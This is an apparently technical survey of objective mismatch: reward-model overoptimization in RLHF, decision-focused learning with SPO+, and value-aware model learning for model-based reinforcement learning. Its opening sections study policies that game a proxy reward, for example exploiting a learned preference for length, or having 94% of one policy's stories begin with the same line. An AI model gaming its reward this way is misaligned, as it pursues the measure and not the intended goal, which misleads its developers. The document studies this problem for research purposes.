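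Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the curve. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. It labeled 100,000 pairs, and they trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$ as the distance from the starting policy, the change in gold reward followed

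$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the policy improves at first and $\beta$ how fast the improvement diminishes. For best-of-N sampling, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

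Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimization. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, and both peaked at almost the same distance.

The optimizer's curse alone would not make the gold reward fall. If the proxy score were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold reward would keep rising with the proxy score, but more slowly. If the noise and the gold reward had equal variance, each extra point of proxy score would raise the expected gold reward by half a point. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps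 rewarding it after extra length stops helping.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that algorithms that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model degrade similarly as the policy moves further from its starting point.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied reward models that state in words which of two stories is better. "Thinking" judges write out their reasoning first, while "answer-only" judges just name the winner. The gold standard was a larger answer-only judge trained on Reddit votes. At every size tested, the thinking judges agreed with this gold judge more often on human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained by the answer-only judge reached a higher peak gold rating. The average lead was 126 Elo points, and in five of the eight comparisons the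 lead was clearly larger than the sampling error.

The policies also declined after their peaks, by an average of 60 points with answer-only judges and 130 with thinking judges. In one experiment, training a thinking judge raised its accuracy from about 60% to 83%. The policy trained with it peaked at a rating of 803, then fell to 501, while the policy trained with the untrained judge ended at 542. If the developers had stopped at the peak, the more accurate judge would have produced a far better policy. In another experiment, a judge saved partway through its training, at 79.2% accuracy, produced a better policy than the later version at 82.3%.

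These results do not show that reasoning makes a judge worse, because the two kinds of judge also differed in their training method, and the gold standard was itself an answer-only judge from the same model family, which may have biased it toward the answer-only group. Another model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two groups of policies and showed no clear preference, choosing the answer-only group's story 42 times. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only group's best policy began with the same line. A human reader would probably object to that, so the gold rating may have been overoptimized too.

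Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the gold rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that the average gain over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

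where $K$ is the KL distance that the policy may move, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise the limit, and only more data can. Data raises it very slowly. Doubling the limit takes roughly the fourth power of the original number of comparisons, or a trillion in place of a thousand.

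To test this, they trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy could reach. The peak grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$ and clearly more slowly than $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. For the smallest proxies, $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so the square root is less certain than the logarithm. The tests selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy rather than training a new one. Like the other measurements of overoptimization here, they used a model in place of human judges.

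### Low error does not guarantee low regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) examine whether making a reward model's test error small enough prevents overoptimization. They measure error as the average absolute difference between the learned and the true reward over a data distribution, relative to the range of the true reward. They ask how large the regret can be for a policy that is optimal under the learned reward.

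If the data distribution gives every state and action some probability, a sufficiently small average error in the reward model guarantees that the policy trained on it has low regret. But for any fixed error, however small, there are data distributions under which some reward model with that error leads to a policy with high regret. This happens when a bad policy does things that the data hardly cover, because the reward model can be badly wrong about them while its average error stays small.

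For a single prompt, if every response has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$ in the data and the average error is $\varepsilon$, the error on any one response is at most $\varepsilon/p_{\min}$, so regret is at most $2\varepsilon/p_{\min}$. If the rarest response has a probability of one in a million, guaranteeing regret below 0.1 with this bound requires an average error below 0.00000005. Language models can write so many different responses that most have probabilities far below one in a million.

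Suppose that this rare response is worthless and all others are worth 1. The reward model scores the others correctly but gives the worthless one 2.6. Its average error is 0.0000026, but a policy that only maximizes the score will give the worthless response every time.

Fluri and colleagues prove that the problem persists when training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, as RLHF usually does. With a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best policy for the learned reward is

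$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r_\theta(y)/\lambda}$$

In the example, suppose the starting policy gives the worthless response one time in a million and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The response scores 1.6 points more than the others, so training multiplies its odds by $e^{16}$, or about 9 million, and the trained policy gives it about 90% of the time. If the reward model had scored it at 2, its odds would have grown only 22,000-fold, and it would have appeared about 2% of the time. The penalty can keep a rare response rare when the reward model's error is moderate, but not when the error is larger.

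The theorem shows what can happen, but not how often. Ordinary training may not produce such an extreme error on such a rare response, and developers often stop training well before the policy is optimal for the learned reward. But a test on the starting policy's responses is unlikely to rule the error out, because even a sample of 300,000 pairs from that policy would have a 55% chance of not containing the response.

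## Training a predictor on the cost of its decisions

The most direct remedy for objective mismatch is to train the component on the cost of the decisions it leads to. Researchers have developed this idea furthest for one-shot decisions, where a model predicts costs, a solver picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, and the choice does not affect later decisions. Bengio's stock-trading system was an early example.

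As before, $c$ stands for the true costs, $\hat c$ for the predicted ones and $x^*(\hat c)$ for the plan the solver picks. The predictor works from features such as the weather and the hour, and the solver chooses from the set $S$ of plans that satisfy the constraints. If a plan $x$ has the linear cost $c \cdot x$, regret is

$$\text{Regret}(\hat c, c) = c \cdot x^*(\hat c) - c \cdot x^*(c)$$

*Two-stage training* fits the predictor by squared error or likelihood and connects it to the solver afterwards. *Decision-focused learning* runs the solver during training and adjusts the predictor to lower regret.

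The choice between training on prediction error and training on regret matters most when the model class is misspecified. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, fitted two straight lines to the curved costs of two roads, using a single feature that ran from 0 to 2. The planner switches roads where the lines cross. The least-squares lines fit the 20 data points closely but crossed far from the point where the better road changes. The lines trained on regret fit the data very poorly, but they crossed in the right place, between 0.8 and 0.9, and picked the better road for every training example. The predictions of such a model can't be used to estimate arrival times for customers. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest mixing the two losses to get more sensible predictions.

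Decision-focused learning usually needs the true cost of every option in the training data, including the options nobody chose. A company that only logs the roads its vans drove does not have the costs of the other roads. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) lists such partial feedback among the problems that still need attention.

### Getting a usable gradient

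Regret has no usable gradient because small changes in a predictor's estimates usually don't change its decision. In the two-route example, Predictor 1 estimates 23 minutes for Route A and 21 for Route B, while the true times are 20 and 22. After any small change to these estimates, it still picks Route B, so its regret stays at 2 minutes and the gradient is zero.

One way round this is to smooth the solver. During training, it solves

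$$\min_{x \in S}\; \hat c \cdot x + \mu \lVert x \rVert^2$$

The penalty, with weight $\mu$, favors splitting the traffic between routes. With two routes, the share sent down Route A is $\tfrac12 + (\hat c_B - \hat c_A)/4\mu$, cut off at 0 and 1. At $\mu = 2$, Predictor 1 sends 25% of the traffic down Route A, and lowering its estimate for that route to 22 raises the share to 37.5%. Regret now falls gradually as the estimate is lowered, so gradient descent has a nonzero gradient to follow.

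But a large $\mu$ distorts the problem. At $\mu = 2$, Predictor 2, which estimates 30 and 32 minutes and ranks the routes correctly, would send a quarter of its traffic down the slower route. Designers therefore keep $\mu$ small, which brings back the flat regions. At $\mu = 0.5$, Route A gets no traffic whenever its estimate is at least a minute higher than Route B's, so Predictor 1 again has a gradient of zero. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues, 2025) shows that this problem is general, with regret staying constant over large regions even after smoothing.

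Perturbation methods smooth the regret by adding random noise to the predictions and averaging over many draws. With normal noise of standard deviation 1 minute on each estimate, Predictor 1 has an average regret of 1.84 minutes. Lowering its estimate for Route A to 22 minutes reduces this to 1.52, because the noise now reverses the order of the routes more often. Here too, more smoothing gives a more informative gradient but can move the optimum.

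Every draw also requires a run of the solver. *Scalable Decision Focused Learning via On-line Trainable Surrogates* (Signorelli and Lombardi, 2025) reduces the number of runs by fitting a statistical model that takes little compute to the regrets the solver has already produced. Training uses this model where its estimates have low uncertainty and runs the solver elsewhere. In the paper's tests, the decisions were about as good as those of other leading methods.

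### A convex upper bound on regret

Elmachtoub and Grigas replaced regret with a surrogate that is convex in the predictions and never lower than regret. Their SPO+ loss (SPO stands for "smart predict, then optimize") is

$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat c, c) = \max_{x \in S}\,\{(c - 2\hat c)\cdot x\} + 2\hat c \cdot x^*(c) - c \cdot x^*(c)$$

For the two routes, this gives:

| | Highest value of $(c - 2\hat c)\cdot x$ | $2\hat c \cdot x^*(c)$ | $c \cdot x^*(c)$ | SPO+ loss | Mean squared error |
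|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | −20 | 46 | 20 | 6 | 5 |
| Predictor 2 | −40 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 100 |

SPO+ prefers Predictor 2, which picks the right route, while squared error prefers Predictor 1.

The derivation starts from an identity. Every plan that the solver might choose has the same predicted cost, $\hat c \cdot x^*(\hat c)$, so subtracting twice the predicted cost inside the maximum and adding it back outside leaves regret unchanged:

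$$\text{Regret} = \max_{x}\,\{(c - 2\hat c)\cdot x\} + 2\hat c \cdot x^*(\hat c) - c \cdot x^*(c)$$

Here the maximum is taken only over the plans with the lowest predicted cost. Taking it over all feasible plans cannot lower the result, and for Predictor 1 the value stays at its regret of 2 minutes. Replacing $x^*(\hat c)$ with the truly best plan $x^*(c)$ cannot lower the result either, because no plan has a lower predicted cost than $x^*(\hat c)$. This replacement raises the value for Predictor 1 from 2 to 6 minutes and makes the loss convex.

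Training needs only the solver's answers, not its derivatives. One valid gradient is

$$2\,\big(x^*(c) - x^*(2\hat c - c)\big)$$

The second term is the solver's answer when every prediction error is doubled. For Predictor 1, doubling the errors gives 26 minutes for Route A and 20 for Route B, so the solver picks Route B. The gradient is +2 for Route A's estimate and −2 for Route B's, so training lowers Route A's estimate and raises Route B's until they reach 21.5 and 22.5 minutes. With two routes, the loss reaches zero once the predicted gap has the right sign and is at least half the true gap. Requiring a gap of that size leaves some margin for error.

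If there are only two options and the cost is always +1 or −1, regret becomes the classification error and SPO+ becomes the hinge loss. Like the hinge loss, SPO+ is a calibrated surrogate, but under additional conditions. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimizing SPO+ perfectly also minimizes regret if, for given features, the costs have a continuous distribution symmetric about its mean. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) extends this to imperfect minimization by bounding excess regret in terms of excess SPO+ loss.

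The symmetry condition matters in practice. Suppose Route A always takes 22 minutes. Route B takes 20 minutes on four days out of five and 60 on the fifth, when a level crossing is closed, and the predictor's inputs don't show which days those are. Route A is better because Route B averages 28 minutes. Training with squared error leads to predictions of 22 and 28 minutes, and so to choosing Route A. The average SPO+ loss is lowest, at 8, when Route B is predicted to be one minute faster, and it is at least 9.2 for any prediction that favors Route A. With two routes, minimizing SPO+ leads to choosing the one that is faster on most days, even if the other is faster on average. When the distribution is symmetric, the same route is faster by both measures.

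A well-chosen surrogate may be a better training objective than regret, even when a smoothed solver makes it possible to train on regret itself. In 2025 experiments, Mandi and colleagues used the same smoothed solvers to minimize either regret or a surrogate such as SPO+. The surrogates gave lower regret on new data because they still have a slope where regret is flat. Training on surrogates this way matched or beat earlier surrogate methods on three types of problem, and with a fast approximate solver, training time often fell to about a third.

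### Gains on standard problems

Mandi and colleagues compared eleven methods on seven problems in their survey. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson, 2025) cites this work as evidence that decision-focused methods make better decisions than two-stage training in a variety of settings. In the original SPO+ experiments, the advantage generally grew as the model became more misspecified. A linear model trained with SPO+ outperformed a random forest, a much more flexible model, on shortest-path problems with highly nonlinear costs.

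*Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where the advantage disappears or reverses. The researchers measured average regret over the worst tenth of test cases for four problems: choosing a portfolio of 50 assets, finding the shortest path across a 5-by-5 grid, filling a knapsack from 50 items, and scheduling ten tasks under uncertain electricity prices. Each problem had a standard and a long-tailed version. In the long-tailed shortest-path data, for example, some edges had a tenth of their usual cost 80% of the time and three times their usual cost otherwise.

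| Problem | Data | Squared error | SPO+ | Reweighted SPO+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio | Standard | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Long-tailed | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Shortest path | Standard | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| | Long-tailed | 5.36 | 11.04 | 4.99 |
| Knapsack | Standard | 2.30 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| | Long-tailed | 10.73 | 20.54 | 8.18 |
| Scheduling | Standard | 166,331 | 159,213 | 157,237 |
| | Long-tailed | 242,105 | 238,958 | 231,705 |

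On the standard data, SPO+ cut this tail regret by about 30% for shortest path and knapsack and by 4% for scheduling. On the portfolio problem, squared error already had almost no regret, so there was almost no room to improve. On the long-tailed shortest-path and knapsack data, SPO+ did about twice as badly as squared error.

Mandi and colleagues attribute this to SPO+ giving every training example the same weight. But squared error does too, so equal weighting can't explain why SPO+ did worse. The skew is a more likely cause, because these data violate the symmetry condition in the same way as the level-crossing data. Their remedy gives more weight to the examples with the highest SPO+ loss in each training batch, and it beat squared error on all four long-tailed problems. In the level-crossing example, giving the slow day more than four times the weight of an ordinary day would make SPO+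 favor Route A.

Decision-focused training is also slower, because the solver runs for every training example in every pass through the data. On the standard portfolio, shortest-path and knapsack problems, SPO+ took about four to eight times as long as squared error. For scheduling, it took 1,103 seconds instead of 36. Reusing stored solutions cut the time to 98 seconds with almost no change in tail regret.

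Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues avoid most solver runs with *dual variables*, which are prices for scarce resources such as space in the knapsack. Their loss subtracts from each option's predicted value the price of the resources it uses, then applies a smooth version of "pick the best". The solver runs only occasionally, to update the prices. On two classes of problem, this method matched or beat the leading alternatives with much less training time. It works only for problems that involve picking one option from each of several groups. (A more general method, locally optimized decision losses, runs the solver beforehand and fits a cheap approximate loss to each training example.)

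### When ordinary estimation has lower regret

A bakery decides each evening how many loaves to bake. It loses $1 for every unsold loaf and $1 for every loaf it could have sold but didn't bake. It models demand as a normal distribution with an unknown center, and bakes a number of loaves equal to its estimate of that center. Two-stage training estimates the center by maximum likelihood, which gives the average of past demand. Decision-focused training picks the center that would have lost the bakery the least money in the past, which is the median of past demand.

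Suppose first that demand really is normal, with a standard deviation of 10 loaves, and that the bakery has 100 days of records. The average and the median estimate the same center, but the median is noisier, with a variance about 1.57 times as large. Expected regret is about 4 cents a day with two-stage training and 6 cents with decision-focused training.

Suppose instead that demand is 90 loaves on 80% of days and 140 on the rest, so the average is 100 and the median is 90. Baking 100 costs $16 a day and baking 90 costs $10. Two-stage training chooses the average, so it has a regret of $6 a day however many records the bakery collects, while decision-focused training finds the optimal number, 90.

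Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, prove that both patterns hold generally for smooth problems with enough data. Near the best decision, regret grows with the square of the error in the model's parameters. If the model class contains the truth, maximum likelihood has the smallest possible error in large samples, by the Cramér–Rao bound. Two-stage training then has lower regret on average, and it is no more likely than decision-focused training to exceed any given level of regret. If the model class is misspecified, the regret of either method may level off above zero, and the level for two-stage training is at least as high as for decision-focused training.

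A third method skips the model and picks the decision with the lowest average cost on past data. It performs worst of the three when the model class is right and best when the model class is wrong, but it does not extend easily to decisions that depend on features such as the weather.

Real models are always somewhat wrong, so the choice between two-stage and decision-focused training depends on how large the model's error is relative to the sampling noise. If the bakery's demand is close to normal but its average and median differ slightly, two-stage training still has the lower expected regret as long as the difference is below about 0.76 loaves. With 10,000 days of records instead of 100, that threshold drops to 0.076, because more data reduces the noise but not the bias. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) finds in general that decision-focused training performs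 better when misspecification is severe relative to the noise. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* that two-stage training can be better when the model is nearly right.

For linear costs, such as travel times, Hu and colleagues found that the advantage of two-stage training can grow with the amount of data. In their simplest example, a feature $t$ lies between −1 and 1, and the costs of two options differ by $2t$ on average. The best rule switches options at $t = 0$, a point the model has to learn from noisy data. With $n$ training examples, the regret of two-stage training with least squares shrank in proportion to $1/n$, while the regret of training directly on decision costs shrank roughly in proportion to $1/n^{2/3}$. Ten times as much data therefore cuts the regret of least squares to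 a tenth, but cuts the regret of direct training only to about a fifth.

The reason is easiest to see without noise, when a single observation of the cost is enough for least squares to find exactly where the line crosses zero. Direct training uses only which option was better at each observed value of $t$, so it can't distinguish between switching points that lie between two neighboring observations. It discards the size of the cost difference, which is informative when the model is right but can mislead when the model is wrong, as it did with the straight lines fitted to curved road costs.

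Hu and colleagues tested this on a shortest-path problem whose true costs were polynomials of degree five, with between 50 and 1,000 training examples. They compared least squares with SPO+ for three kinds of model. Least squares had lower regret when the model included the correct polynomial terms. SPO+ did better with a plain linear model, although its regret could still be high. With a flexible kernel model, which can approximate almost any smooth function, least squares again had lower regret, close to that of the correctly specified model. Part of the difference between the two methods with the kernel model may come from the optimization, because SPO+ was so slow there that they switched to an approximate training method for the larger samples.

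The kernel result suggests trying a more flexible predictor before changing the loss. This will not always be enough, since the linear SPO+ model beat a random forest in the earlier experiments. Two-stage training also works with any off-the-shelf prediction method and produces forecasts that people can inspect. Hu and colleagues point out that the guarantee for SPO+ requires a well-specified model, which is the case where they expect least squares to do better. The evidence for SPO+ under misspecification is therefore mainly experimental.

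Signorelli and Lombardi argue that the advantage of decision-focused learning is more robust when costs are nonlinear or when the planner can take corrective action later. With linear costs, the solver needs only an accurate forecast of the average cost. But suppose the bakery loses $9 for each missing loaf and $1 for each unsold one, and its software sets production equal to predicted demand. A perfect forecast of average demand then leads the bakery to bake too little, because its expected loss is lowest when it bakes enough to cover demand on 90% of days. Decision-focused training raises the predictions to that amount, which compensates for the software ignoring uncertainty.

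## Training a dynamics model on the values it implies

Applying decision-focused learning to a dynamics model would mean running the planner, and often retraining the policy, after every change to the model. An approach that needs less computation is to identify what the planner uses from the model's predictions and train the model to get that right. *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski, 2017) proposed such a loss for planners that rely on a value function.

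### The value-aware loss

To judge an action, a planner of this kind adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the state that follows:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim M(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[V(s')\right]$$

Here $M(\cdot \mid s,a)$ is the real distribution of next states. If the reward is known and the planner uses a learned model $\hat M$ in place of $M$, its estimate of the action is wrong by $\gamma$ times the difference between two expected values. The *value-aware loss* is the square of that difference, averaged over the recorded states and actions:

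$$L_V(\hat M) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat M}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim M}[V(s')]\big)^2\Big]$$

Suppose a certain push on the cart-pole leaves the cart slightly left or slightly right of center with equal probability, and the pole stays up either way. Both states have a value of 10, and a state with the pole down has a value of 0.

| | Left | Right | Pole down | KL divergence | Expected value | Value-aware loss |
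|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 50% | 50% | 0% | | 10 | |
| Model 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.51 | 10 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.11 | 9 | 1 |

Likelihood training favors Model 2 because it has the lower KL divergence. But Model 2 undervalues the push by 1, so the planner may choose a worse push instead. Model 1 mispredicts where the cart goes but gives the push its true value.

A model that is nearly perfect by likelihood is also nearly perfect by the value-aware loss, because the error in expected value is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ times the largest absolute value of any state. However, the bound is loose. For Model 1, it allows an error of 10.1, but the actual error is zero.

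### From the worst case to the current estimate

The loss needs a value function, which the system usually does not have before it has a model. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski dealt with this by guarding against a whole class $\mathcal F$ of possible value functions. For each state and action, their loss uses the function in the class that makes the model look worst:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[\sup_{V \in \mathcal F}\big|\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat M}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim M}[V(s')]\big|^2\Big]$$

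If this loss is zero, the model gives the right expected next value for every function in the class, wherever there are data. The designers have to choose the class in advance, and training has to solve a maximization problem inside the minimization. The maximization is easy for linear value functions because it has a formula, but there is no such formula for neural networks. If $V(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$ for a fixed list of features $\phi$ and a weight vector $w$ of limited length, the worst-case error is proportional to the distance between the expected features in the model and in reality.

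Using a broad class of value functions also loses much of the benefit. Wei and colleagues cite a proof by Asadi and colleagues that if the class is all functions with a limited slope, the worst-case loss is equivalent to a Wasserstein distance. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. When the system and the model are both deterministic, it is the distance between the predicted and the real next state, so the loss is squared prediction error again.

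Farahmand (2018), in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, replaced the worst case with the value functions that the planner actually computes. Value iteration, a standard planning method, starts from a rough value function $V_0$ and repeatedly improves it:

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \Big( r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim M}[V_k(s')] \Big)$$

Each step needs the expected value of only one function, $V_k$, which is already known. The system can therefore fit a model for $V_k$, take one step with it, and refit the model for $V_{k+1}$. With $n$ recorded steps, the loss is

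$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(V_k(s'_i) - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat M(\cdot \mid s_i,a_i)}[V_k(s')]\Big)^2$$

Each record contains only one next state, so in a random environment $V_k(s'_i)$ scatters around the true expected value and this sum does not reach zero. The scatter does not depend on the model, so on average it does not affect which model scores best.

If a model predicts the expected value of $V_k$ exactly, the next step of value iteration is exact. If every refitted model does this, planning gives the same result as it would with the real dynamics. Farahmand also proved that, for a given value function and under some technical conditions, the fitted model approaches the one in its class with the lowest value-aware loss as data accumulate, even if the class doesn't contain the real dynamics. Likelihood training would instead approach the model with the highest likelihood.

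The guarantee on the final policy is weak. The bound on its regret multiplies the largest model error by $2\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is about 19,600 at a discount factor of 0.99, and by another factor that grows when the data cover few of the states that later policies might visit. Farahmand left experiments to future work.

### Value equivalence

Many different models can have a value-aware loss of zero. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the set of all such models. They call two models *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if, for every policy $\pi$ and function $v$ in those sets, both models give the same result for

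$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v(s')]\big]$$

in every state. For this push, Model 1 is equivalent to reality for any function that values left and right equally. If engineers move the target to the left end of the track, the two sides no longer have the same value and Model 1 no longer suffices.

Adding value functions to the set rules out more models, until only the true dynamics remain. A problem with 100 states and 4 actions has 39,600 free transition probabilities. If the model must give the right result for ten linearly independent functions under every policy, at most 36,000 degrees of freedom remain, and a hundred such functions leave none. A designer who needs the model for only a few value functions can therefore choose among many models, some of which may be much simpler than the true dynamics.

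Likelihood training can fail to select a value-equivalent model even when the class contains one. For example, if the class contained only Model 1 and Model 2, likelihood training would pick Model 2. Grimm and colleagues tested this on two small games and cart-pole, using data from random actions and models with restricted capacity. Training for value equivalence generally led to better policies than likelihood training, with the largest advantage for the models with the least capacity.

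These results concern a single step of planning. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) instead requires every policy in a set to have the same long-run value in the model as in reality. If the set contains all deterministic policies, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in reality, because the model gives each of them its true value. The model can still be quite unrealistic. For example, in a grid world with four rooms, one such model moved the agent diagonally, which the real rules forbid, but its errors cancelled out and every policy kept its true value.

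The guarantee fails if even one policy is left out, because that policy may be the only optimal one and the model may underestimate its value. In practice, an agent can check only the policies it has tried or has data about.

### MuZero's loss

MuZero, a DeepMind system that reached state-of-the-art results in chess, Go and Atari games, trains its dynamics model on predicted values and rewards. A network first compresses the current observation into a latent state $z^0_t$. The dynamics model then takes $K$ recorded actions and predicts the latent states $z^1_t, \dots, z^K_t$ that follow. Two further outputs estimate the value $v$ and the reward $\tilde r$ at each of them. In simplified form, the loss is

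$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \big(V_{t+k} - v(z^k_t)\big)^2 + \big(r_{t+k} - \tilde r(z^k_t)\big)^2$$

The target $V_{t+k}$ is the sum of the next $n$ recorded rewards and the estimated value of the state reached after them. Training needs only recorded sequences and the system's own value estimates, and the loss has no term for reconstructing the observation from the latent state.

Grimm and colleagues proved that, if the errors in the value estimates are spread fairly evenly over the states, the model's squared value error for the policy that collected the data is at most a constant times the average of this loss. A loss of zero would therefore guarantee the right value for that policy, but not that the model ranks other policies correctly. To widen the guarantee, they stored past policies with their value functions and trained the model on those too. This gave a small but significant improvement in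 the median score over 57 Atari games.

In a random environment, the loss cannot reach zero because the recorded returns vary. The proof also discards the variance of the model's predictions, so training may lower the loss by reducing that variance without changing the value error.

### Why early versions did worse than likelihood training

The iterative loss looked better than likelihood in theory but worked poorly with neural networks. In 2022, Voelcker and colleagues identified two causes. First, the value function is trained only on states in the data, so its output elsewhere is arbitrary, yet the loss evaluates it at whatever state the model predicts. Second, many different states share the same value, so the model can reach a low loss by predicting a state far from the real next one and then fail to recover when the value function changes.

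Suppose a pendulum's recorded speeds lie between −5 and 5, and the real next state has a speed of 2 and a value of 9. The value network was never trained on a speed of 40, but its output there is also 9, so a dynamics model that predicts a speed of 40 has a loss of zero. After its next update, the value network gives 9.2 at a speed of 2 and −30 at a speed of 40, and the loss for this prediction rises to about 1,540. Gradient descent then follows the value network's slope around 40, which is arbitrary, and may push the prediction even further out.

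Voelcker and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum that a weak motor has to swing upright. To isolate the effect of the loss, they trained a policy and its value function without a dynamics model and saved the value function every 200 steps. They then fitted dynamics models to the saved value functions in order, switching to the next every 1,000 training steps. The training states covered the whole state space evenly. They compared the iterative value-aware loss with squared error and with their own loss, which weights prediction errors by the slope of the value function.

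With a linear dynamics model, the value-aware loss gave the lowest value error, as the theory predicts for a model too simple to represent the pendulum. With a small neural network of 16 hidden units, training on this loss fitted the first value function well but diverged rapidly once the value function changed. The network had learned to predict states that the pendulum cannot reach but whose values happened to be right. The other two losses stayed stable and converged to about the same solution.

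The training states covered the whole space, so collecting more data would not have prevented this failure. It came from the network's flexibility, which also lets it fit complicated dynamics. The test used only one simple system, with value functions that did not depend on the fitted models. In a full model-based system, the model's errors also affect the next value function, which could make the instability worse.

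### Sampled losses reward low variance

Another problem arises when the model is stochastic, meaning that it predicts a distribution of next states. The iterative loss then contains an expected value that training usually cannot compute exactly. The simplest substitute is to draw one next state $\hat s$ from the model and compare its value with that of the recorded state $s'$. In their 2025 work on calibration, Voelcker and colleagues showed what this does to the loss. Its average is

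$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V(\hat s) - V(s'))^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[V(\hat s)] - \mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[V(\hat s)] + \mathrm{Var}[V(s')]$$

The first term is the value-aware loss, and the last does not depend on the model. The middle term penalizes the model for predicting a range of values, even when the real values vary just as much.

Suppose the real next state has a value of +1 or −1 with equal probability. There is also a state with a value of 0.5, but none with a value closer to zero.

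| Model | Squared error in expected value | Variance of predicted value | Variance of real value | Sampled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True dynamics | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always predicts the 0.5 state | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |

The sampled loss is lower for the wrong model than for the true one, even though the class contains both, so it is not a calibrated surrogate. More data cannot correct this, because these are the average losses that unlimited data would give. Averaging several draws from the model divides the middle term by the number of draws, which reduces the bias. With four draws, the expected value under the lowest-loss model is off by about 0.08 instead of 0.5.

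Voelcker and colleagues remove the bias by estimating the middle term and subtracting it. The estimate needs at least two samples from the model for each recorded step, which adds computation but requires no extra data from the environment. In the example, the true dynamics then score 1, while the model that always predicts the 0.5 state still scores 1.25.

MuZero's loss also trains the value function, which introduces a second bias. Even a perfect model will often sample the state worth +1 when the recorded next state was worth −1. The loss then pulls the estimated value of the +1 state toward −1. Over many such pairs, the estimated values of both states move toward their average of 0, and the planner can no longer distinguish them. Subtracting the variance does not fully fix this, because it ensures only that the average over the predicted states is correct. Voelcker and colleagues therefore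 recommend using the corrected loss only for the model and training the value function on real states.

A deterministic model avoids the variance term because it makes only one prediction. They also proved that, for a single step, such a model can be sufficient even in a random environment, though the proof doesn't show that training will find one. If the states form a continuum and the value function is continuous, some state between the one worth +1 and the one worth −1 is worth exactly 0, and the model can predict that state.

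### How much the correction helps

Voelcker and colleagues first tested the correction on randomly generated problems with 50 states, each of which could lead to ten others. They kept the policy fixed, limited the models' capacity and measured the error in the estimated values over 1,000 problems per setting. When the environment was nearly deterministic, the correction made no difference. With more randomness, the corrected iterative loss reliably gave the lowest error, below both the uncorrected losses and likelihood training. The MuZero-style loss did badly even in nearly deterministic environments, because the bias depends on how random the model is, and the models started out very random.

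They then trained agents on seven difficult control tasks, three with a simulated humanoid and four with a simulated dog. For stochastic models with the MuZero-style loss, the correction clearly improved the humanoid's performance. It helped less with the iterative loss, where the bias affects the model but not the value function, and it made little difference for the dog.

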